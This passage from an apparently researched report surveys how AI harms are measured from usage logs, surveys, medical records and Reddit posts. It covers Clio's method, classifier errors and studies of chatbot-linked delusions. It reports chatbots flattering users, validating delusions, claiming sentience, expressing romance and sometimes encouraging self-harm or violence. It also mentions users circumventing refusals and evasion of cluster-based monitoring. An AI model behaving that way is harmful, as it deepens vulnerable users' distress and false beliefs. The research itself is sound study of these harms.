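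WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but the larger dataset is no easier to interpret. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in the collection, so it uses only conversations from before September 2024.

### What people ask for and what researchers study

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used ShareGPT to find out whether research on language models matched what people wanted from them. The team had GPT-4 label the subject and task of 94,145 samples, some of them parts of longer conversations. Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and judged none of them entirely wrong. The team compared the results with 2,911 English text datasets that researchers had shared on Hugging Face.

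Over two thirds of the research datasets were for answering questions or classifying text, such as deciding whether a review was favourable. Most of their material came from Wikipedia and the news. Users almost always wanted the model to write something. About a fifth of their requests were for help with code and another fifth with writing. Requests for advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%) were less common, and researchers had rarely studied these tasks in this form. One user wrote that their father called them names and had threatened to throw them out, and asked whether they should be concerned.

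A test based on Wikipedia can detect a wrong date but contains no correct answer to that user's question. The study is therefore good evidence that common research tasks missed much of what people asked for. It is weaker evidence against harm taxonomies, because the DeepMind list covered bad advice and misplaced trust in chatbots two years earlier.

### How Clio works

Anthropic had records of how its own customers used Claude, which avoided the problems of a public demonstration site. But the conversations contained private information and were far too numerous for people to read. Tamkin and colleagues add that companies are under competitive pressure not to publish usage data, since rivals could use it to learn about their customers.

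Clio has Claude models do most of the reading, in five steps:

1. **Extracting attributes.** For each conversation, Clio records attributes such as the language and the number of exchanges. A model also answers a question chosen by the analyst, such as what the user asked for, in two sentences at most.
2. **Clustering.** Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups, or clusters.
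3. **Describing the clusters.** A model reads a sample of 50 summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
4. **Building a hierarchy.** The model proposes broader headings, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to a heading. It repeats this until there are few enough headings at the top to browse.
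5. **Exploring the results.** Analysts look through the clusters on a map or a tree, and can colour them by an attribute such as language.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

The Clio paper illustrates the process with conversations from WildChat. In one, a user typed a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' grievances against England, including the words "(1 Point)". Clio summarized the conversation as a request for answers to multiple-choice questions about the history of the colonies. It then put the conversation in a cluster for multiple-choice questions on history and politics, under a top-level heading about academic writing, research and educational content.

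Each step is accurate, but "(1 Point)" suggests that the user was copying from a graded quiz, and the summary leaves this out. An analyst looking for cheating would have had to ask a different question, such as whether the user seemed to be taking a test. Clio builds its clusters from the bottom up, but the analyst's question determines which details reach them. If the question covers only what users requested, the results will not show how often Claude's answers were wrong. A conversation about a sudden headache could appear under health advice with no sign that the chatbot had blamed it on a hangover.

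Clio protects privacy in four layers. The model omits private information from its summary of each conversation. Clio then discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model omits private information again when it describes the remaining clusters, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information.

To test these protections, Anthropic ran an automated audit on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions that analysts would see. The auditor was itself a model, though it had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. It treated details as acceptable if they narrowed a person's identity down to a few thousand people. The audit measured accidental leaks and did not test whether an attacker could extract private details on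 purpose.

### How accurate the results are

For the main accuracy test, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

This is strong evidence that Clio can sort conversations into categories someone has already named, but weaker evidence that it can discover categories, because the team supplied the 20 headings for this test. When Clio produced its own headings, the team judged most of them sensible, though many questions about geopolitics went into a cluster that also covered technical problems with computers. The artificial conversations may also have been easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each to fit a single category.

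Clio's accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, the subjects that matter most for a study of harm. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to discuss such topics, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

People also checked 200 real conversations against Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. These summaries usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps an analyst searching for misuse but could make misuse look more common than it is.

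### What people use chatbots for

The million conversations were a random sample from 17 to 24 October 2024. They came from the free and Pro versions of Claude, so they exclude business customers. Developing web and mobile applications was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations. Writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams, modelling traffic, and having Claude run a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for elderly people.

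Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on the public logs and found that coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations. Zhao and colleagues had estimated 6.7% for WildChat, using a different classifier on the first messages of a sample of English conversations. Estimates of even ordinary uses can therefore depend heavily on the method, and harmful uses are usually harder to define than coding.

ChatGPT's users differed from Claude's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages.

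OpenAI has since published newer figures. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice now leads with 28.1% of requests and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. Many people may have moved to specialised tools for programming, so the decline in coding requests need not mean that they use AI less for it.

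These differences affect which harms a company should look for first. Insecure code would have been a sensible priority for Claude in 2024, while bad personal advice would matter more for ChatGPT. A ranking of harms based on one company's logs could be wrong for the other, or for the same company two years later.

The companies' categories can also split up a subject. A question about a headache could count as practical guidance or as seeking information, so neither total shows how often people ask about their health. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorts conversations by subject instead. Its panel is 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. Its share peaked at about one in eight at 5 or 6 in the morning.

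This is a good use of such data because DeepMind's researchers, who had listed bad medical advice as a risk in 2021, could not have known that health would become such a common subject. The figure measures exposure to the risk, not how many answers were bad or how many people acted on them. The panel also consists of volunteers, and people with the most embarrassing questions may not have joined.

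The latest releases from both companies focus on work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Economists could use the data to study how AI is spreading, but it isn't designed to measure harm.

In March, Anthropic (2026) published a report on how people used Claude during one week in February. According to PPC Land, the sample again contained a million conversations, and people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations more often than newer users. The gap remained after Anthropic accounted for the type of task, the model and the country. But people whose conversations went badly may have stopped using Claude before six months, and the logs don't show what they did afterwards.

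### Misuse spread over many accounts

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes two of the four privacy protections, the minimum cluster sizes and the final check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts. This makes Clio more useful for enforcement, but the findings about misuse come from a less private version than the one Anthropic uses to study ordinary use.

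In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated to produce spam, and removed them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would have missed this network even if it had judged each one correctly.

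Clio also exposed a set of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several that resold access to Claude. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff used it to look for political misuse. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic prohibits.

Tamkin and colleagues then used Clio to check the automated classifiers that Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning), and the team compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

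The classifiers wrongly flagged some harmless requests, including questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because a CV contains so much personal information that the request looked like an attempt to track someone. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed, so these misses don't measure how much harmful content it produced.

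The team treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. In a check of 200 conversations, the ratings had agreed fairly well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the comparison could reveal only disagreements, so it would have missed any harmful kind of conversation that both Claude and the classifiers considered harmless.

### A new kind of harm, or a known one in more detail?

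Most of these findings belong to categories that researchers had written about for years, such as toxic content and political manipulation. Reselling access to Claude breaks Anthropic's terms, but it most obviously harms Anthropic itself.

The spam network is a better candidate for a new harm, although spam itself was already well known. DeepMind's list has no entry for it, and the one harm that Li and colleagues later added to earlier lists, "overburdening ecosystems", covers something similar. Clio showed how one group was using Claude to produce spam, which helped Anthropic stop them.

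The mistaken flags are the most interesting case because the fault lies in a safety measure rather than in the model or its user. DeepMind's list has no entry for this either. A job seeker could be worse off if a company restricted their account over a CV. But the paper does not report that anyone lost access or was otherwise harmed, so the flags are evidence of a risk and not yet of a harm.

Tamkin and colleagues say they did not set out to classify every harm, and they may have left out findings that would have helped attackers. For instance, when Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, staff used Clio to watch for problems nobody had anticipated. The paper reports that staff improved their safety measures and took action against some accounts, but it does not describe the harms involved.

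Anthropic's results therefore only partly support its criticism of earlier frameworks. The spam network shows that usage data can reveal patterns that no test of a single conversation would find. Weidinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, noting that bias may show only across many outputs. To show that frameworks written without usage data miss important harms, Anthropic would have needed to publish an example of such a harm.

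### What the logs leave out

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge Clio's limits. It covers only Claude's users, and its privacy protections remove detail, including some clusters about public figures and organisations. It can miss a harmful project that someone splits into innocent-looking requests and sends to different companies' models. Like any analysis of logs, it also can't show what happens after the chat ends.

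In April 2026, Anthropic began a survey to try to fill the last gap, Claude's effects outside users' sessions. The survey asks people how AI is changing their work and opportunities, which can't be learned from conversation logs alone. In its June report on Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into these effects.

More conversations do help with rare events, but less than one might expect. The rule that finding no cases in a million random conversations still allows a rate of three in a million comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that any one conversation is not a case is 1 − *p*. The chance of finding none in *n* conversations is therefore (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

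(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table shows how easily a sample of a million can miss a rare harm:

| True rate | Chance of no cases in a million conversations | Expected cases in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 3 in a million | 5% | 3,000 |
| 10 in a million | Less than 0.01% | 10,000 |

A company might accept 3,000 rude answers in a billion conversations, but 3,000 cases of encouraging a user to commit suicide would be a disaster.

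The calculation also assumes that the tool detects every case. If it detected only half, the limit would double to about six per million, or 6,000 in a billion.

Clio can also miss rare dangers because it looks for clusters rather than single cases. For their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assumed clusters of 100 conversations. Twenty conversations about a new danger might be scattered among clusters of that size and not show up in any cluster's title. Yet 20 cases in a million conversations would mean about 20,000 in a billion. Anthropic does not publish the number of clusters it uses, because people running coordinated accounts could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

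A targeted search can do better. Before its election analysis, Anthropic asked a model whether each conversation related to US politics, then ran Clio only on those that did. At the paper's prices, running Clio on a billion conversations would cost nearly $500,000, which a large company could afford if it were looking for a serious enough harm. The analyst would still have to know what to ask, as Anthropic did by the time it searched its transcripts for the 2026 break-ins.

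## Psychological harms measured in real conversations

In 2021, DeepMind researchers listed overreliance on systems that seem human as an anticipated risk. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, reports that the Danish psychiatrist Østergaard hypothesised in 2023 that realistic conversation with a chatbot could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations or disordered thinking.

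Experts had named the harm before newspapers began to report cases of "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis. But they did not know how such conversations unfold, how many people have them, or who is most likely to be hurt. Researchers have since looked for answers in chat logs, company-wide estimates, medical records and accounts from the people affected.

### How the conversations unfold

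For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and some had already told their stories to journalists. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 cases involve delusions because of how the sample was selected.

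The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person's log accounts for 31% of the messages, and two people's logs for almost half, so percentages of all messages mostly reflect a few heavy users.

Team members read samples of the logs and proposed labels for what they saw, drawing partly on clinical questionnaires on psychosis. They cut an initial 53 labels to 28. Some describe what users do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others describe what chatbots do, such as claiming to be sentient. Nearly 400,000 messages were too many to label by hand, so the team used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

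By this count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. In 21.2% of their own messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. About half the logs involved a supposed scientific discovery, such as a way to travel faster than light.

The order of the messages is more informative than the totals. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The association is strong, but the exact multiples are uncertain because Moore and colleagues describe them both as likelihoods and as odds ratios, which differ when events are common.

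Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. Affection may have kept people talking, or people already inclined to talk for hours may have been more likely to express it.

In one log, a user writing a screenplay with a chatbot grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play the character. The user fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters. Someone who checked only the first few messages would have seen only the work on the screenplay.

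The longest conversation in the collection had 5,067 messages, while the simulated conversations that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used to test chatbots lasted six turns. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests should reflect long-running use by vulnerable people, which ordinary collections of chat logs do not capture.

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed that 69 expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 expressed violent ones. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They discouraged violence after 16.7% of the violent messages and encouraged it after 33.3%. (The paper gives 17% for encouragement in one place, but that is probably the figure for discouragement.) One participant died by suicide while messaging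 a chatbot. The percentages come from a few people in severe distress, so they don't show how chatbots usually respond to a crisis.

It is hard to tell from such logs whether the chatbot is leading the user or only following. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), by some of the same researchers, compared two statistical models of these conversations. A model in which the user and the chatbot each influence how delusional the other's later messages are fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. This suggests a feedback loop in which the user voices a belief, the chatbot endorses it, and the user comes back with a stronger version.

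This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots made anyone worse. A user who has stopped sleeping might send increasingly delusional messages whatever the chatbot wrote. With about 390,000 messages, even a weak influence could produce a clear statistical result.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger and less selected set of conversations. The researchers used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to adopt Claude's moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Where beliefs were at risk, Claude most often gave flattering agreement to something the user already thought, and seldom invented the falsehood itself. In one group of conversations, it treated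 ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that people were stalking the user.

Most of these users sought Claude's agreement and then built on it. They also seemed to like it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted. A company that relied on bad ratings to find harm would therefore miss many of the conversations in which users adopted false beliefs, though it would find some of those in which users regretted acting on Claude's advice.

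### What happened afterwards

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians read each account and recorded what it mentioned.

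Delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47 accounts. Of all 185, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

Nobody verified the accounts or the diagnoses, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on whether an account described delusions. The form for second-hand accounts may also have prompted some answers, because it included a question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious and listed delusions and isolation among the harms to tick.

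The second-hand accounts are still valuable, because a relative may report a harm that the user would never put in a complaint or a survey. These accounts mentioned a loss of insight, meaning that the person could not recognise their own condition, 38 percentage points more often than first-hand accounts did. This is expected, since someone in the middle of a delusion does not usually think they have one.

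The belief that an AI was conscious was prominent both in these accounts and in the 19 logs. The two studies are not independent evidence, though, because both drew on the Human Line Project and may include some of the same people. Morrin and colleagues say their sample cannot show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too inclined to flatter and agree. The timing is weak evidence about cause, and Morrin and colleagues note that the cluster of dates may simply reflect the growing number of people using chatbots.

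### How often it happens

Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations at random, so they could estimate rates. A model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does next. They counted a distortion as "actualized" only if the conversation contained some sign of it, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

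| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

A conversation qualified as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or if it supplied fabricated information. The second can happen to anyone, so the 0.076% is not a rate of delusions. The two "actualized" rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

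The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of the total. Claude's overall rate would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters.

In conversations that users rated, problems of this kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

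OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated rates among users as well as messages. In a given week, an estimated 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belonged to more than one group.

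ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was at least 560,000 people and 0.15% was at least 1.2 million. Those numbers are large enough to justify a great deal of safety work, but they estimate how many people in trouble use ChatGPT, not how many it harmed or helped. They would include someone who was already psychotic before opening the app and someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor.

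The two companies' rates also cannot show which chatbot is safer. Anthropic's figures are shares of conversations and depend partly on how Claude behaved, whereas OpenAI's depend on signs of distress in users. The unit alone can change a rate substantially. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages.

OpenAI also used its data to estimate that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of inadequate responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% compared with the August 2025 version. OpenAI defined "inadequate" itself, and the clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

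### Why most flags for a rare harm can be wrong

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because with events this rare even small differences in measurement have a large effect. Suppose that a harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 chats. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 chats:

- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
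- 99,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. An analyst who reported the share of flagged chats as the rate of harm would give a figure of 1.1%, eleven times the true one. The classifier is the same in every row of the next table, and only the frequency of the harm changes:

| True rate of the harm | Correct flags per 100,000 chats | False flags per 100,000 chats | Share of flags that are right |
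|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

An analyst who knew the classifier's error rates exactly could correct for the false flags, but the corrected estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chats and the analyst thought it flagged 0.9%, the corrected estimate would be about 2 harmful chats in 1,000, twice the true rate.

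Sharma and colleagues' classifier rated only 0.076% of all conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, so it can't have been wrong as often as the one in the example. But if it wrongly gave that rating to just 0.04% of conversations, about half of the severe ratings would be false. Their main check could not rule this out. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" rating passed even if the person had chosen "moderate". Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as high-precision estimates.

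False positives matter for the 19 logs too, even though delusions were common in them. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, Gemini applied the label being checked 49 times, and a majority of the human raters agreed in 19 of those cases. The raters found 25 cases in total, about half as many as Gemini. Gemini's agreement with the raters was especially poor on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, at barely better than chance.

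Moore and colleagues therefore recommend "a healthy uncertainty around claims of proportion based on LLM annotators", which applies to their own percentages too. Their counts of suicidal and violent messages are more reliable because people read every flagged message, rejecting 12 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 51 of the 133 for violent ones. This check is much harder at a company that built its analysis tool so that staff would not have to read users' conversations.

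### Asking people instead

A survey does not need a classifier. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 of these regular users completed the main survey properly. The questions were about security and privacy, not psychological harm, but the study is a good example of what a survey can reveal.

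Over a third had given a chatbot material they had not created, which could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Among those who used chatbots at work, 24% had connected one to another program, such as their email or calendar, and 12% had both connected a chatbot and given one material they had not created. About a fifth of those who used chatbots at work, and a quarter of those who used them in their leisure time, never removed sensitive details from what they typed.

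More than a quarter of the people asked had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to. Their reasons were entertainment, curiosity about its limits, and wanting particular information, each given about equally often. One was writing a book and needed help with a gory scene. A company's log would contain the attempts but often not the reasons, so an analyst might mistake them all for attacks.

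Only 5% of the regular users relied on a single chatbot, so any one company's logs would show only part of what most of them did. In the same survey, over half did not know that companies could use their conversations to train models.

But people can report only what they notice, remember and are willing to admit. Grosse and Ebert note that someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not see this as sharing sensitive information. The problem is worse for delusions. A survey could ask people how many hours they spend with a chatbot or whether they have stopped seeing friends, but asking whether the chatbot had convinced them of something false would be of little use.

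### Who is at risk

Medical records can fill part of this gap, because a clinician has assessed the patient. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept only patients with a psychotic disorder, and read the notes that remained. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of the people whose records were searched.

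Of these 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 (18%) among patients with psychosis who had used AI for something harmless, such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. The groups are small, but the difference is large and would give doctors a reason to ask new patients about chatbot use.

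Of the 28 people who had a first psychotic episode, 16 had already been in hospital for psychiatric care and 25 had already taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new ones in a previously healthy person in only three.

By contrast, 45% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied suggested a new mental illness, but the clinicians who coded them agreed poorly on that point. Only 32% of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. This is probably too low, because the form for second-hand accounts had no question about one. Among people who described their own experience, the figure was 55%.

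Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, one of which was 0.01% of messages. This looks like a coincidence, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, not a share of messages. The hospital's figure depends on a patient mentioning the chatbot and a clinician writing it down, so the true number of cases is probably higher.

In a Danish study, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, PsyPost reports. They found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, according to Moore and colleagues. That is about 0.07%, five times the share in Tennessee, but it includes harm to mental health in general, not only psychosis.

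None of this evidence establishes that chatbots cause psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that the reported cases can suggest mechanisms but cannot show that talking to a chatbot caused or worsened anyone's symptoms. People who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots because they can't sleep or have fallen out with their friends. A stronger study would follow similar people over time and compare those who use chatbots heavily with those who don't. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a more modest study, planned with Stanford University, that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

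Developers can act on what the logs contain without waiting for proof of causation. DeepMind's 2021 entry on overreliance could have led a developer to remind users that they were talking to a machine. Moore and colleagues make the more precise recommendation that general-purpose chatbots should not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. The other studies give reasons to test very long conversations, distrust high ratings, and take particular care with people who show early signs of psychosis. Overreliance is still a reasonable name for much of this harm, but the name alone would not have led a developer to these measures.

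## A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

Surveys and medical records take months to gather, and researchers have to decide in advance what to ask or search for. Rowe and colleagues used a quicker source, the complaints and worries about AI that people post on Reddit. They had a language model sort the posts into categories of harm, then compared the categories with the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, which come from earlier frameworks. The posts are good evidence of how known harms happen in daily life, but weaker evidence that experts had missed those harms.

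### From 5.7 million posts to 47 subcategories

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own subject. The researchers hand-labelled 124 posts from 90 subreddits, such as r/ChatGPT and r/scams, and used them to write instructions for recognising a post about AI harm. They then had a Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, apply these instructions to a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026. They kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of harm posts and collected 5.7 million posts from them, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. Gemini classified 575,000 of these as describing an AI harm. The researchers excluded comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, and counted a hypothetical danger only if the writer was clearly distressed about it.

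Gemini then did most of the remaining work:

1. **Summarising.** It recorded six features of each post, including who was affected and how serious the writer thought the harm was, and wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
2. **Extracting concepts.** It listed the harms in each summary as short phrases, such as "API token leaks", with an average of 4.89 per post.
3. **Merging.** It combined the phrases in batches of 200 to remove duplicates, until about 43,000 were left.
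4. **Grouping.** It arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into categories, each with between two and eight subcategories.
5. **Assigning.** It went back to the full posts and gave each one every label that it was at least 70% certain about.

This produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories, for about $3,500 in total computing costs. The paper reports 1.6 million phrases, but 575,000 posts at an average of 4.89 phrases each would yield 2.8 million. The lower figure matches an earlier run on 326,745 posts from 12 months, so it is probably left over from that run.

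Rowe and colleagues describe the taxonomy as entirely bottom-up, and they did not show Gemini an existing list of harms when it built the categories. But the features in the first step were partly based on the categories of two incident databases, and Gemini used those features to write the summaries. Its training data probably also included expert taxonomies. Some of the overlap with the expert list could therefore come from the model rather than from Reddit.

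The categories are also suspiciously even: eleven of the twelve have four subcategories, and the other has three. People's complaints are unlikely to divide so evenly. Rowe and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how human researchers would have divided the same posts. The method also dropped the 23,000 or so least common phrases before grouping the rest. This is a weakness in a tool meant to detect new harms, because a new harm may start with only a few posts.

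### How many posts describe a harm

To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that Gemini had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 35 described an AI harm, a precision of 0.70. If that holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts do not describe an AI harm. Because the sample is small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 110,000 to 250,000.

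Only one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample described a harm, and the paper reports that the filter caught 97% of harm posts. But the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, while in the full collection Gemini rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million rejected posts described a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 harm posts and caught about 80%. One error is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but 97% is probably too high for the full collection.

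The researchers chose a loose filter to avoid losing unusual reports, and expected the later labelling to remove irrelevant posts. But Gemini put only 21,629 posts under "other". If close to 170,000 posts were irrelevant, most of them must have received a harm label.

| Category | Posts | Share of 575,000 |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration and dissatisfaction | 259,820 | 45% |
| Hallucinations and other inaccuracies | 94,005 | 16% |
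| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% |
| Technical glitches and outages | 80,345 | 14% |
| Platform governance, such as wrongful bans | 77,704 | 14% |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 | 13% |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% |
| Financial harm and scams | 65,094 | 11% |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2% |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | 2% |

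The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can have several labels. The largest subcategory, with 99,458 posts, is "low-severity annoyances and minor inconveniences", defined as having negligible impact, so the totals reflect irritation more than harm. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), an earlier study of Reddit posts about seven chatbots, also found that users most often reported performance failures.

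Some of the smaller counts are more useful, especially compared with the 499 news-based incidents that Li and colleagues coded, which included only one case of addiction and one of over-reliance. On Reddit, addiction, dependency and over-reliance account for 19,100 posts, more than deepfakes (14,929). Political manipulation accounts for 19% of the incidents but only 0.4% of the posts. Neither source shows how often these harms occur, but the differences support the suspicion that incident databases miss harms that happen in private.

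### The comparison with the expert list

Two researchers judged separately whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of the repository's 24 subdomains. They agreed on 21 and settled the other three by discussion.

| Coverage | Subdomains of the AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|
| Full (13) | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups; leaked or inferred private information; attacks on AI systems; false information; loss of a shared reality; disinformation and surveillance; fraud and manipulation; overreliance; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; unreliability |
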